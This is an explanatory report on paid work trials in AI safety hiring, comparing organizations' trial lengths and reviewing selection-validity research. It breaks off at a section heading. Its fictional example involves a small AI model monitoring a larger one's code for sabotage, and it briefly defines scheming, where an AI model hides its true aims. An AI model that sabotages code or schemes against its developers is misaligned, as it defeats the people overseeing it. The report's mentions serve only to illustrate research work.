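# Paid work trials in hiring AI safety researchers

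## What a paid work trial is

A paid work trial is the last stage of hiring at some organizations that do AI safety research, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A finalist works for pay on the organization's own projects alongside its staff, usually for one or more weeks, before the organization decides whether to offer them a permanent job. Software companies also use paid trials. Employers who run trials say that interviews tell them too little about how a person works, while critics say that few people who already have a job can take part.

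### An illustration

Ines, the finalist in this example, and her project are fictional. The steps come mostly from *Why and how we do work trials at Linear*, in which the software company Linear describes its procedure. Linear's trials last two to five days, but Ines's lasts two weeks, which is closer to what a safety researcher might encounter.

Ines has passed a coding test and two interviews. Her interviewers score her and vote, and they invite her to a two-week paid trial because most of them already want to hire her. The recruiter proposes dates and a daily rate. Ines signs a contract for the trial, and a non-disclosure agreement because she will read unpublished work. Her pay does not depend on whether she is hired.

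Meanwhile, the research lead looks for a project that matters to the team and is small enough to give some kind of answer in ten working days. Linear's teams first agree on what a successful result would look like, then write the task. Ines's team uses a small AI model to check the code a larger one writes for sabotage, and her question is whether the small model misses more sabotage as the programs get longer.

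On Monday Ines gets access to the team's chat, documents and code, a budget of computing time, and a kick-off meeting with the four people she will work with. Linear's *Work Trial Template*, the plan that its candidates receive, schedules a kick-off on Monday, a check-in on Wednesday and a presentation on Friday, and tells candidates not to worry if they hear little praise. Ines's trial follows the same sequence but lasts twice as long, and she leads the check-ins herself. At the first one she reports that the watcher misses nearly everything in long programs. By the second she has found that her own script was cutting the programs off halfway, told the team, and rerun the experiment. The true effect is much smaller, but her supervisor will remember how she handled the mistake longer than the final number.

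On the second Friday, Ines presents her results. Each member of the project team writes down a judgement before reading anyone else's. The team takes a blind vote and talks it through with examples, and then the hiring manager decides. At Linear, anything short of a strong yes counts as a no, although the company says its trials "aren't for weeding candidates out". Ines hears the decision and the reasons for it. If she doesn't get an offer, she is still paid for the two weeks.

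### What the staff are watching

Most of a safety researcher's day is ordinary technical work. FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley, describes the job in its *Research Scientist* posting as scoping research directions, implementing and running experiments, and analysing and writing up the results. In practice, a researcher who has a question about how an AI model behaves writes code that puts the model in a situation that would reveal the answer. They run the code many times, read the output, find that a mistake caused part of it, fix the mistake and choose what to run next.

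*What is it like doing AI safety work?* (Woods and Barnett, 2023) collects descriptions of researchers' routines. On days of experiments, one researcher spent about six hours coding, one hour reading and one or two hours in conversation. Another spent one to six months coding and running experiments before a project either worked or he changed direction, and then about another month on the final runs and the paper. Those hours date from early 2023, and the mix has surely changed since. Project length matters more for work trials, because a trial of a week or two covers only part of a project and rarely includes its end.

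A researcher's speed matters a great deal. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, written by a supervisor, puts 70% of the weight on getting ideas to work quickly. A researcher who does very well on this measure hears an idea one day and reports the next day whether it worked. They bring more results to the weekly meeting than they can cover in the hour, so they have to pick the ones that bear on a decision. Researchers also need to choose their experiments well. *Research & Careers in Safety*, part of a course by the MIT student group MAIA, teaches newcomers to rank possible experiments by how much they would learn from each.

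Some safety research involves far less code. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical group in Berkeley, the daily work is closer to mathematics. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), by a visitor with a background in statistical physics, describes colleagues arguing at a whiteboard over a combinatorics problem. A trial there would test different skills from Ines's trial, but in both places the staff see how someone chooses a next step and what they do when it fails.

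### Four features

In a paid work trial, an organization pays a finalist to do work whose results it wants for its own purposes. The finalist works alongside staff, with access to them and their tools. The organization has not yet made a lasting offer, and it uses the trial to help decide whether to make one.

| Practice | Pay | Real work | Alongside staff | The lasting job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
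| Work trial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undecided; the trial helps to decide it |
| Work test | Often | Seldom | No | Undecided |
| Internship | Usually | Often | Yes | Usually no decision pending |
| Fellowship | Usually a stipend | Often | Often | Usually no decision pending |
| Fixed-term contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | None; the post ends on a set date |
| Probation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Offered and accepted |

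A work test is the easiest to tell apart from a work trial. It is a set task of a few hours that a candidate usually does alone at home, earlier in the hiring process. Some safety organizations use both and name them separately. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, lists take-home work tests and an in-person work trial as different steps on its *Careers* page. Palisade Research's *Palisade is hiring Research Engineers* lists a paid work test of two to eight hours, then an interview, then a trial lasting weeks.

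Real work is the first feature of a trial that employers drop as they grow. Lenny's newsletter article *Adding a work trial to your interview process* draws on interviews with founders of six companies known for trials. One of these, the software company PostHog, used to give candidates actual work and now gives them a realistic task whose result it will never use. Its chief executive said that actual work raised awkward questions about who owned the result and whether the candidate had to become a contractor, and that the code had grown too large for a newcomer to be useful in a day. PostHog still calls this a work trial, but candidates for product manager do the task at home, which makes it a work test for them.

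Internships and fellowships are harder to distinguish from work trials, because a good one can also include pay, real work and colleagues. Fellows in the Redwood Research stream of MATS, a research training programme, collaborate with staff of Redwood Research, a safety organization, usually on projects their mentors assign, with weekly and sometimes daily meetings. But a finalist in a work trial has applied for a job and will get an answer, while a fellowship ends on a set date with no promise of a hiring decision, though a job sometimes follows. The visitor to ARC spent two weeks there on small research problems that the staff chose, much as a finalist would, but this was not a work trial because the trip began with an invitation over dinner and no application was pending.

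A trial ends unless the employer makes an offer, whereas on probation, the first months of a job that someone has already accepted, the job continues unless the employer ends it. Gumroad, another company in Lenny's survey, takes candidates on as contractors for four to six weeks and calls this a trial, but by its founder's description it is probation, because "you're hired by default" and will probably be fired if you fall behind the team.

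### One name for several practices

Employers often use these terms loosely. Cohen (2024), in *Help GiveWell test a new research work trial*, asked for volunteers to try out a five-hour "late-stage work trial" for GiveWell, which researches charities. It paid $461, or about $92 an hour, and volunteers had two weeks to return it. By the definitions above, this is a well-paid work test. On GiveWell's blog, a researcher hired earlier recalled a 20-hour paid work trial. Giving What We Can's *Hiring retrospective* describes a two-hour "work test" followed by an eleven-hour "work trial". FAR.AI's research trials run for days or weeks, but its *Recruiter* posting includes a half-day work trial.

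The looseness causes real confusion in arguments about whether trials are fair. Rockwell (2023), in *An Incomplete List of Things I Think EAs Probably Shouldn't Do*, objected to trials that force people to leave a job merely to be considered for another. The post appeared on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which overlaps with the AI safety field. Will Bradshaw replied there that people use "work trial" for three different things:

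- take-home tasks or timed online tests of roughly two to eight hours;
- short trials, usually of one to three days, before an offer;
- long trials, often of several months, that work as an extended paid probation.

Bradshaw and Rockwell disagreed less than it first seemed, because they had trials of different lengths in mind. Bradshaw understood a work trial to usually mean one to three days, and thought a candidate could do one by taking a day or two of holiday. Rockwell replied that the complaint was about long trials, especially what looked like a growing norm of one to three months.

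Neither was talking about Ines. A trial of one or two weeks is too long to fit into a couple of days' holiday and far too short to live on, so it falls between Bradshaw's second and third items. Another commenter, keller_scholl, divided trials into one to eight hours, up to 40 hours, and one to six months. These categories include a one-week trial but not a two-week one. An argument about a three-day or three-month trial applies only partly to a two-week trial, and anyone using it has to say which part applies.

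### Two borderline cases

A two-day visit is the first hard case for the definition. METR's in-person trial typically lasts about two days, and METR covers travel and pays for the trial where visa rules and other restrictions allow. Such a visit has all four features if the visitor does real work with the staff, but other activities can quickly fill the time. Generally Intelligent's *Our technical hiring process* (2023) describes a two-day "trial project" at the AI company's San Francisco office that can also include a close reading of the candidate's résumé and a session where the candidate questions the company. Candidates for remote jobs may do the project from home and spread out the hours, and the more they work alone, the more the project resembles a work test.

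A two-day visit can be a work trial, but its length should be stated. Without a stated length, "work trial" is best kept for visits of a week or more. Two days leave time for only one attempt, so Ines would have left with her false result or no result at all.

The other hard case is a contract that everyone expects to be renewed, though nobody has promised it. ARC appoints visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks, and most of its team started that way so that both sides could check the fit. ARC does not call this a trial, but Lightcone, which runs the online forum LessWrong and an event campus in Berkeley, does use the word. It follows a short first trial with an "extended trial" of one to three months if it expects things to work out.

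Work that ends unless the organization makes an offer is a trial for anyone who wants the permanent job, even if they expect to get it. The same appointment is a fixed-term post for someone who is not a candidate, such as a mathematician who spends ten weeks at ARC and always meant to return to a university. Lightcone says that many people cannot do three months without quitting their job and "need a firmer offer". If they get that offer, and the employer can easily end the job, the same three months become probation, and the candidate carries less of the risk.

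### How to say whether a trial works

Suppose an organization puts 20 finalists through a trial and makes offers to 8. Suppose also that it knows how all 20 would have done in the job, which no real employer can know.

| | Would do well | Would do poorly | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offer | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| No offer | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The two people who got offers but would do poorly are false positives, and the four who got no offer but would have done well are false negatives.

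Validity is the correlation between a hiring score and later job performance. It is 0 if the two have no straight-line relation and 1 if performance rises with the score in an exact straight line. With a verdict and an outcome that are both yes-or-no, the correlation is (6 × 8 − 2 × 4) / √(8 × 12 × 10 × 10), or about 0.41.

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. One way to test a trial's reliability would be to give the same 20 people another two weeks, with a different project and supervisor, and see whether the same 8 get offers. If the two lists overlap no more than they would by chance, the first trial mostly measured luck, which does not predict how someone will do over the next year. Research trials are prone to this because a sound experiment can fail when the idea behind it is wrong. Linear collects judgements separately, which is a partial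 check because it shows whether people who watched the same trial agree, but not whether a different project would have gone the same way.

Moving the hiring bar reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If this organization adopted Linear's rule that only a strong yes counts, it might make 5 offers, 4 of them to people who would do well. False positives would fall from two to one, and false negatives would rise from four to six. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

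An employer can see when it has made a poor hire, but not when it has rejected a good researcher, who goes to work somewhere else. Linear reports that it has kept 96% of its staff over four years of trials. That is encouraging about the people it hired, though staying is not the same as doing well, but it doesn't show whether Linear turned away good candidates. GiveWell makes offers to fewer than one in a thousand applicants for senior research roles, and in its *Senior Recruiter, Research* posting it wonders whether that means it is very selective or is losing good candidates. One task for the new recruiter is to find out how well early screening scores predict performance in the work trial, which would tell GiveWell whether the two stages agree. To learn whether either stage is accurate, GiveWell also needs to know how past hires turned out, which is also on its list.

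## How long safety organizations' trials last and what they offer

A trial at a safety organization usually lasts one or two weeks. FAR.AI, Palisade and Lightcone advertise trials of about that length, while METR now asks for about two days. Other employers, including Google DeepMind's safety team and the UK AI Security Institute, describe their hiring stages without mentioning a trial.

The main evidence here is job postings, few of which are dated, so some of the dates below come from clues in the text. FAR.AI mentions GPT-5 in its postings for research scientists, research engineers and senior research engineers, so all three date from August 2025 or later. The events cited in Palisade's posting for research engineers suggest that it dates from late 2023 or soon after. Palisade also advertised four non-research jobs in late 2024, and its posting for a remote *Senior AI Researcher* was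 online in October 2025. Lightcone's posting mentions AI 2027, a forecast published in April 2025, so it was written after that. The terms for ARC and METR come from their websites as of November 2026.

| Organization | Role | Date | Length | Place | Pay | Flexibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAR.AI | Research scientist; senior research engineer | August 2025 or later | 1–2 weeks | Berkeley or remote | Paid | May find another way to test fit |
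| FAR.AI | Research engineer | August 2025 or later | Up to 1 week | Berkeley or remote | Paid | May find another way to test fit |
| Palisade | Research engineer | Late 2023 or soon after | Ideally 1–3 weeks | Berkeley, partly remote | Not stated | Open to adapting it |
| Palisade | Executive assistant; content, operations and policy leads | Late 2024 | Ideally 1–3 weeks | Berkeley, partly remote; policy lead possibly Washington | Paid | Open to adapting it |
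| Palisade | Senior AI researcher | October 2025 | 1 day, then 1–2 weeks | Remote | Paid | None stated |
| Lightcone | Designer, campus manager, generalist | After April 2025 | 1–2 weeks, then 1–3 months | Not stated; campus in Berkeley | Not stated | "Quite negotiable" |
| ARC | Visiting researcher (borderline case) | November 2026 | Typically 10 weeks | Not stated | Not stated | Length can change; direct hiring has a higher bar |
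| METR | Roles in general | November 2026 | About 2 days | In person | Paid where visa and other restrictions allow; travel and lodging covered | Not every candidate does every stage |

Only METR says where its trial takes place. For FAR.AI and Palisade, the table lists the location of the job, so a candidate for a remote job at FAR.AI would have to ask whether the trial is remote too.

None of these organizations publishes its trial pay rate. FAR.AI advertises a salary of $120,000 to $190,000 for research scientists. Two weeks at that rate would be roughly $4,600 to $7,300 before tax, but FAR.AI does not say that trial pay is based on that salary. Lightcone aims to pay its staff about 70% of what they would earn in industry and does not mention trial pay.

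### One to three weeks

Before the trial, FAR.AI's research scientist candidates spend a little over three hours on a 72-minute programming assessment, a brief screening call and two one-hour interviews. The trial then lasts one or two full-time weeks (40 to 80 hours), so it makes up more than 90% of the time FAR.AI has to judge a finalist.

FAR.AI asks research scientists and senior research engineers for a trial of one to two weeks, but research engineers for only up to a week. The difference may reflect the work, since engineers mostly carry out experiments while scientists also choose them, and good choices take longer to show. That wouldn't explain the longer trial for senior engineers, though. The policy may also have changed. FAR.AI reported more than 30 staff in the scientist and senior engineer postings and more than 40 in the engineer posting, so the shorter trial is probably newer.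 FAR.AI may have cut the length for everyone or only for research engineers.

Palisade has moved towards a two-step trial. It asked research engineer candidates to go straight from an interview to a trial of one to three weeks, which it admitted was "a big ask". A year later it asked the same of executive assistant candidates, so the demand was not specific to researchers. In its posting for a remote senior researcher, Palisade put a paid trial day first and limited the longer trial to two weeks. Either side can stop after the first day if it goes badly. The posting does not repeat Palisade's earlier offer to adapt the trial to the candidate, though that may mean little, since it describes the whole process in five short lines.

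Lightcone builds infrastructure for the field and does no research, so its trials test designers, event staff and generalists. They also take the most time. Passing the first trial leads only to a second, and the two together last roughly 5 to 15 weeks. Candidates may also work longer weeks than at FAR.AI, where full time means 40 hours, because Lightcone says that many of its staff routinely work 60. At that pace, a finalist would work 120 hours in two weeks, compared with 80 at FAR.AI.

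Lightcone's staff often work in pairs on a single priority and spend hours talking it through, so they would spend a lot of time with a newcomer in a week. One of Lightcone's operating principles is to tell people as early as possible that something isn't going to work out, and a short first trial gives it an early chance to do that.

### What a finalist can negotiate

Almost all of these employers say they can be flexible, but in different ways. FAR.AI "may be able to" replace the trial with some other test. Palisade would keep the trial but change its format. Lightcone is willing to discuss a firmer offer instead of the long second trial.

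None of these organizations publishes how many finalists ask for a change to the trial, what those finalists get, or whether they receive job offers as often as people who do the standard trial. A finalist deciding whether to ask can rely only on the employer's wording, which is friendly but commits the employer to very little.

### Ten weeks at ARC, and two similar fellowships

People usually join ARC's team through visiting appointments, which it offers all year. It also considers people directly for permanent posts, but that path has "significantly higher requirements".

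A mathematician who can't visit ARC for ten weeks therefore needs a stronger application than one who can. This is reasonable from ARC's side, since it knows less about someone it has never worked with and needs better evidence of other kinds. FAR.AI doesn't publicly set a higher bar for candidates who take its alternative tests.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that now concentrates on AI governance and communication, planned a similar programme for 2026. In *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship*, Brewer and Barnett (2025) described an eight-week fellowship, remote except for a first week in Berkeley with flights and housing paid. Fellows choose a project in the first week and work on it for the other seven under the team's guidance. Brewer and Barnett wrote that one of the main goals was to find full-time hires, which makes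 the programme closer to a trial than most fellowships are.

However, fellows earn much less than researchers. They receive $1,200 for a 40-hour week, or $30 an hour. MIRI's *Technical Governance Researcher*, a permanent post on the same team, pays $120,000 to $200,000 a year, or about $2,300 to $3,800 a week. A fellow who hopes for that job earns about half the bottom of that range while MIRI decides whether to hire them.

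Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a longer fellowship. USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school, told its students that the next round would start in January 2027 and last four months. Fellows get mentors from Anthropic's research staff and about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic doesn't guarantee offers, but it tells applicants that strong performance may show that they would fit in. It says that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer, and elsewhere that over 35% joined. The two figures may cover different cohorts, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that fellows turned down offers.

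Either figure shows that an organization can hire heavily from a programme without calling it a trial.

### How METR went from weeks to days

METR's trials used to be much longer. METR, which began as ARC's evaluations project, set up a form in early 2023 for anyone who might want to work there. In the form, titled *General Expression of Interest*, METR told candidates that after some work tests and interviews it would "optimally" hold a trial of one to four weeks, and that it was open to working out the details with each of them. To support trying people out, it described how its operations lead had once approached someone about a small project at another organization. The project went well, and that person became a leader at a prominent effective altruism organization.

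METR advertised for a remote research assistant, with applications due by January 3, 2024, and said the final stage of hiring was usually "a few-week trial period".

For a while after that, the postings don't give the trial's length. By October 2024 METR was asking for "an in-person trial" in its *Head of People* posting, and it used the same words a month later in *Technical Recruiter*, also a non-research job. Among research postings, the phrase appears in METR's *Research Stream Lead*, online by December 2025, and *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, from March 2026. In both, METR said that it judged candidates primarily by work tests, usually held an in-person trial as well, and could be flexible about the trial.

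METR's website listed a trial of about two days by May 2026 and still did in November. METR therefore shortened the trial sometime between January 2024 and May 2026, from as many as twenty working days to about two.

METR has published no reason for shortening its trials. Work tests were already its main way of judging candidates in January 2024, when trials lasted weeks, so a new reliance on them does not obviously explain the change. METR now lists more kinds of assessment, though. Candidates in 2024 typically did one to three work tests and one or two interviews, whereas the current process can also include a code screen and separate technical and behavioural interviews. It is unclear whether METR added these to make up for a shorter trial.

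In its early forms, METR promised to pay for the longer work tests but did not say whether it would pay for the trial. It now generally pays for both.

Old terms can stay online after an organization has changed them. In June, METR's job feed (METR, 2026) still included the general-interest form with its trial of one to four weeks, although METR's website had listed a two-day trial since at least May. The feed also included the research posting from March, but METR had removed the sentence about an in-person trial, so the posting no longer mentioned one.

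### Employers that list no trial

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on existential risks from AI, described its hiring process in 2026. The team reads applicants' CVs and notes, holds a short screening interview, and invites a fairly small number of people to about four remote interviews. A very small number then have interviews to match them with a team. The process has no work trial but still usually takes at least a couple of months.

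The interviews include some conditions of the real job. Candidates may use AI coding agents as much as they like in every engineering interview, and the team expects most people who don't use them to fail.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives technical candidates one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. For UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a job with a deadline of September 30, 2026, it listed six possible stages:

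- an initial assessment;
- a screening call;
- a research interview;
- a technical assessment;
- a behavioural interview;
- a final interview with senior leaders.

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Its *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* describes a screening interview, a take-home test of about two and a half hours, three technical interviews and a final interview with the chief executive. Apollo says the technical interviews closely resemble tasks from the job. Its *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* follows the same pattern, so Apollo seems to usually hire researchers this way.

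Timaeus, which applies a mathematical theory of learning to AI alignment, is harder to classify. Its hiring process for jobs advertised in January 2026 was short: a paid four-hour assessment that simulated the work, a 30-minute call, a 30-minute technical interview and references. But the jobs were hourly contracts, paying $50 to $100 an hour and funded by grants that ran for six months to a year. Timaeus hoped to keep successful contractors for longer but could not commit to this without further funding.

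To the contractor, this may feel like a very long trial. But an employer running a trial normally has a job to fill, whereas Timaeus might have to let even an excellent researcher go if the funding didn't come.

There is less evidence about trials for Anthropic's permanent jobs. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* has rules for take-home assessments and live interviews, both of which candidates do without AI unless Anthropic tells them otherwise. It doesn't mention trials, but its purpose is to explain when candidates may use AI, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic holds none. MIRI's posting for a governance researcher is even less informative because it lists no hiring stages.

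### How common trials are

Three of these eleven organizations advertise a trial of a week or more. That proportion is a poor estimate of how common trials are across the field, because the eleven are well-known organizations rather than a random sample. Redwood Research has also run trials, and others surely have too.

Counting organizations also gives small employers as much weight as large ones. Palisade had three staff, one of them part-time, when it first advertised for research engineers. Lightcone has a core team of seven generalists, and FAR.AI had a little over 40 people. The UK AI Security Institute describes itself as the largest team in the world working on advanced AI risks. If the large employers really don't use trials, the share of safety jobs that involve a trial is lower than the share of organizations that use them.

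Trials and tryout appointments may also be partly a local habit. FAR.AI, Palisade, Lightcone, METR, ARC and MIRI are all based in Berkeley, and the practice could have spread through ties between them. METR grew out of ARC, and Palisade shared an office with MIRI in late 2024. But six organizations are too few to tell, and Berkeley has so many safety groups that some of those using trials would be there even if location had no effect.

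Even a complete collection of postings would show only what employers plan to do. METR says that candidates usually go through "a combination or subset" of its stages, and three weeks was Palisade's ideal length for a trial. The UK AI Security Institute adjusts its process to the candidate, so it could add a trial that it never advertised. It would be more useful to know how many people each organization hired last year, how many of them did a trial first, and how long those trials lasted, but none of the eleven publishes those figures.

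## What weeks of joint work can show that interviews cannot

The case for a trial of a week or more rests on four claims:

1. Success in research depends on choosing good problems, dropping dead ends, using feedback and working without close direction.
2. These traits show only over days or weeks.
3. Interviews and short tests therefore miss them.
4. Supervisors can read the traits correctly during a trial.

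If all four are true, an employer can learn something important from a trial that they can't learn from an interview. The claim that interviews miss the traits is the most doubtful, because an employer may be able to predict a trait from an interview without observing it there. Similarly, a runner's five-kilometre time is a fair guide to their marathon time, even if nobody has seen them run a marathon.

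### The four traits in Ines's two weeks

Ines, the fictional finalist, wants to know whether a small AI model misses more sabotage as programs get longer. On her first Tuesday, she takes forty programs the team already has and pads them to different lengths, which takes an afternoon. Building a large new set of sabotaged programs would take most of the week, and she tells her supervisor it isn't worth doing if length makes no difference in the padded programs. The supervisor has seen how she chooses a problem and how she tries to answer it with little work.

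At the first check-in, a colleague says that the misses jump suddenly at one length, when they should rise gradually. Ines uses the feedback rather than defending her graph. The next morning she opens the raw inputs and finds that her script has been truncating the programs.

In the second week she rewords the small model's instructions to try to explain the small effect that remains. After a day and a half, every wording has given the same result. She stops, writes two lines on why, and spends the rest of her time repeating the main measurement on more programs. Her supervisor sees when she gave up and what persuaded her.

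The supervisor is also travelling for a day that week, and Ines's computing budget runs low. She cuts the number of runs herself and asks a colleague about the one thing she can't decide alone. Another finalist might have waited a day for permission, or changed the research question without telling anyone.

Only the dead end really needed a second week. Ines made her choice on Tuesday in under an hour, and an interviewer could have described the same situation and asked what she would do first. But an interviewer couldn't easily reproduce her reaction to criticism of work she had spent three days on.

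There is some evidence that employers want these traits. For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot, which runs courses on AI risk, spoke to hiring managers in research, policy and communications. Their main difficulty was finding people who could own and lead work independently. They wanted research leads who could scope a question, choose a method and ask questions that open up new directions. This shows what managers look for, but nobody has checked whether people with these traits go on to do the best research. Choosing problems well also matters less for an engineer whose supervisor assigns the projects.

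### What an interviewer can find out in an hour

*Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, a post by Marius Hobbhahn from about 2023, makes a strong case for interviews. Hobbhahn had run 70 to 100 interviews in a year for Apollo Research, and was surprised by how well he could judge a candidate's fit in so little time. Expertise was harder to fake than he had thought, because a well-chosen question quickly reveals the limit of what someone knows. He thought it very hard to pass for a good machine learning engineer for 60 minutes without being one. A bad day could lower someone's performance, but by less than the difference between a strong candidate and a weak one. He also found that most people were honest about what they couldn't do.

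As a candidate in 2022, Hobbhahn reached the final stages at several safety organizations but got no offers. He came to think that each organization had chosen the right person.

His evidence is limited. Apollo was new, so he had little time to see how its hires turned out, and he could not see how the people it rejected would have done. His best example is also about technical skill, which an hour of questions should reveal most easily, and it tells us less about whether someone will abandon research that isn't working.

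Hobbhahn compares two candidates with similar backgrounds and good ideas, one of whom has also finished a three-month project and published the code. He argues that an employer can judge that candidate far better, partly because finishing the project is evidence of productivity and endurance. He also grants that employers usually have only three to ten hours of interviews to go on. So he accepts that some traits show only over months, but he thinks an employer can judge them from work it did not observe.

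Others in the effective altruism movement, by contrast, find trials so much more informative than interviews that they can't imagine filling or accepting a long-term job without one. They also expect trials to help most when the employer knows least about a candidate, and worry that without trials, organizations would hire more people they already know.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Hobbhahn's stronger candidate has a public record, which gives an employer some of the evidence a trial would. Someone who has spent five years at a company that publishes nothing may be just as good but have no such record, so an employer would learn much more from giving them a trial.

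Employers who have run trials tend to like them. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Takeaways from EAF's hiring round* describes a search that began with 66 applicants and ended with four people in a trial week. The foundation became more convinced that a trial belonged in its process. It was unsure whether its interviews had added much, though it thought this might be because of how it ran them. PostHog's chief executive told Lenny that people's performance in trials often surprises the company, given what it thought of their skills after the interviews.

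That surprise is weaker evidence than it sounds. Everyone who reaches a trial has already done well in interviews, so their interview scores are close together and can't explain much of the difference between them. This would happen even if the interviews had been excellent at screening out everybody else. The employer also can't tell from a surprising trial which of the two judgements was wrong.

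An interview can also include some of the work. *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, by a hiring manager and grantmaker, describes interviews that probe a candidate's argument in depth, to get as close as possible to watching them do philosophy. An interviewer at a safety organization could give Ines a graph with a suspicious jump in it and see what she asks. This would take twenty minutes, but she would know that she was meant to question the graph.

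### AI has weakened some short tests

Hobbhahn wrote before AI systems could do much of a candidate's work. Expertise is easier to fake now, at least over a video call. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, describes tools that help candidates cheat in remote interviews, and suggests that remote companies with paid trial weeks seem unaffected. Elicit, which makes AI software for researchers, reports in *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* that candidates used AI to answer screening questions as they were asked. It also found that a coding tool could solve most of the technical tasks from its two-year-old interview within a couple of minutes.

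Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a test failing. Hume designed a take-home test for hiring engineers at Anthropic who make AI models run faster. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and over 1,000 have taken some version of the test. One early candidate scored far above everyone else, and soon after joining he found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, with little evidence of their ability besides their score.

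This is a counterexample to the claim that short tests miss what matters, because four hours were enough to find people who would have been overlooked on the basis of their CVs.

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole test to Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every candidate, so Hume wrote a harder two-hour version, but Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score on it. Its replacement is a set of puzzles that use a very small, unusual instruction set. Early scores were consistent with the quality of candidates' past work, but the puzzles resemble the job much less than the earlier tests did. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the puzzles may be out of date too.

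The work left for Hume's colleagues is mostly hard debugging, designing systems and working out how to verify that they are correct. Hume finds this work difficult to test objectively "without a lot of time or common context", both of which a trial provides.

But AI has also made some interviews more revealing. Elicit lets candidates use AI agents in its deeper technical sessions and watches how they direct the agents. One candidate spent the first ten minutes reading the specification and planning with an agent, chose which requirements to put off, and noticed a gap in the specification that most others had missed. The candidate impressed the interviewers despite not finishing every requirement. Other candidates accepted large changes to the code after a glance.

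An interviewer saw someone set priorities in ten minutes, which counts against the idea that this ability takes weeks to appear. AI has done the most damage to tests that candidates take alone and assessors score by the finished product, and less to interviews in which somebody watches the work.

### What the selection research measured

Personnel psychologists have spent about a century measuring how well hiring methods predict job performance, which they call validity. For many years, the standard summary was *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which covered 19 methods. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the 1998 figures with the lower ones from the same group's 2022 revision.

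| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Job tryout | 0.44 | No estimate |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions, usually based on an analysis of the job, and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed procedure. In an unstructured interview, there are no set questions, and the interviewer forms an overall impression. A work sample test is similar to a work test: candidates do a hands-on simulation of part of the job, such as repairing a set of faulty motors.

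A job tryout is the closest thing in the table to a work trial, and in 1998 it ranked below the structured interview. This research therefore gives weak support to employers who cite it in favour of trials. But it is also weaker evidence against trials than it looks, because the tryouts in these studies were what this report defines as probation. Employers hired people with minimal screening, watched them for typically six to eight months, and dismissed those who fell short.

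A short trial of finalists would probably do worse than the estimate of 0.44. Two weeks give a supervisor far less to go on than six months. Finalists also differ less from one another than barely screened workers do, which makes it harder for any method to tell them apart. On the other hand, Schmidt and Hunter observed that supervisors hate dismissing people and gradually lower the standard to avoid it. A work trial partly avoids this problem because nobody has to be dismissed.

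The figure is also old. Schmidt and Hunter took it from a 1984 review, which was also their source for work sample tests. When the Effective Altruism Foundation consulted Frank Schmidt's 2016 update, it found that work tests had gone from the best predictor to a much weaker one, while structured and unstructured interviews both did well. The foundation then trusted work tests less, but still used them because it thought that doing a job's tasks well must be some guide to doing the job.

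The 2022 revision lowered its estimate for work samples to 0.33, but they are still among its five best predictors because most other methods fell too. Sackett and colleagues are best known for finding that earlier estimates were overcorrected for range restriction. That can't explain the drop for work samples, because Schmidt and Hunter had been unable to apply that correction to them. Newer data are the likelier reason. New data might also lower the figure for tryouts, but the revision has no estimate for them.

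The error concerned range restriction. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, its staff's scores will vary less than its applicants' scores. This makes the correlation between score and performance lower among staff than it would have been among everyone who applied. Researchers want the figure for applicants, so they adjust the correlation upwards.

Take an invented study that finds a correlation of 0.31. Supervisors' ratings are an imperfect measure of performance, so researchers first divide by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If that reliability is 0.60, the result is 0.31 / √0.60, or 0.40. If applicants' scores also spread 1.5 times as widely as employees' scores, the second adjustment gives

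(0.40 × 1.5) / √(1 + 0.40² × (1.5² − 1)) = 0.55.

The formula is sound, but researchers often misapplied it. They took the size of the adjustment from studies that tested applicants and followed them into the job, where the restriction can be large. But about 80% of studies tested current employees, whom the employer had almost never chosen by that test. Their scores usually varied nearly as much as applicants' scores, so the right answer in the example would be close to 0.40. By applying the large adjustment to every study, researchers made many methods look better than they were.

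Critics replied that range restriction can matter among current employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but in their analysis it matters only when an employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer, using a method that correlates above 0.70 with the test. They think few of the studies met both conditions. Many safety organizations hire fewer than a tenth of their applicants, so if one compares its staff's old interview scores with their performance, the interviews will probably look less predictive than they are.

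Structured interviews vary widely in how well they predict job performance. Their average validity is 0.42, but the middle 80% of the estimated range runs from 0.18 to 0.66. Some of that spread comes from differences between jobs and between studies, and some from how carefully employers design their interviews. A safety organization that compares a trial with a careless interview may therefore overestimate the advantage of trials over interviews.

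### What a trial adds to an interview

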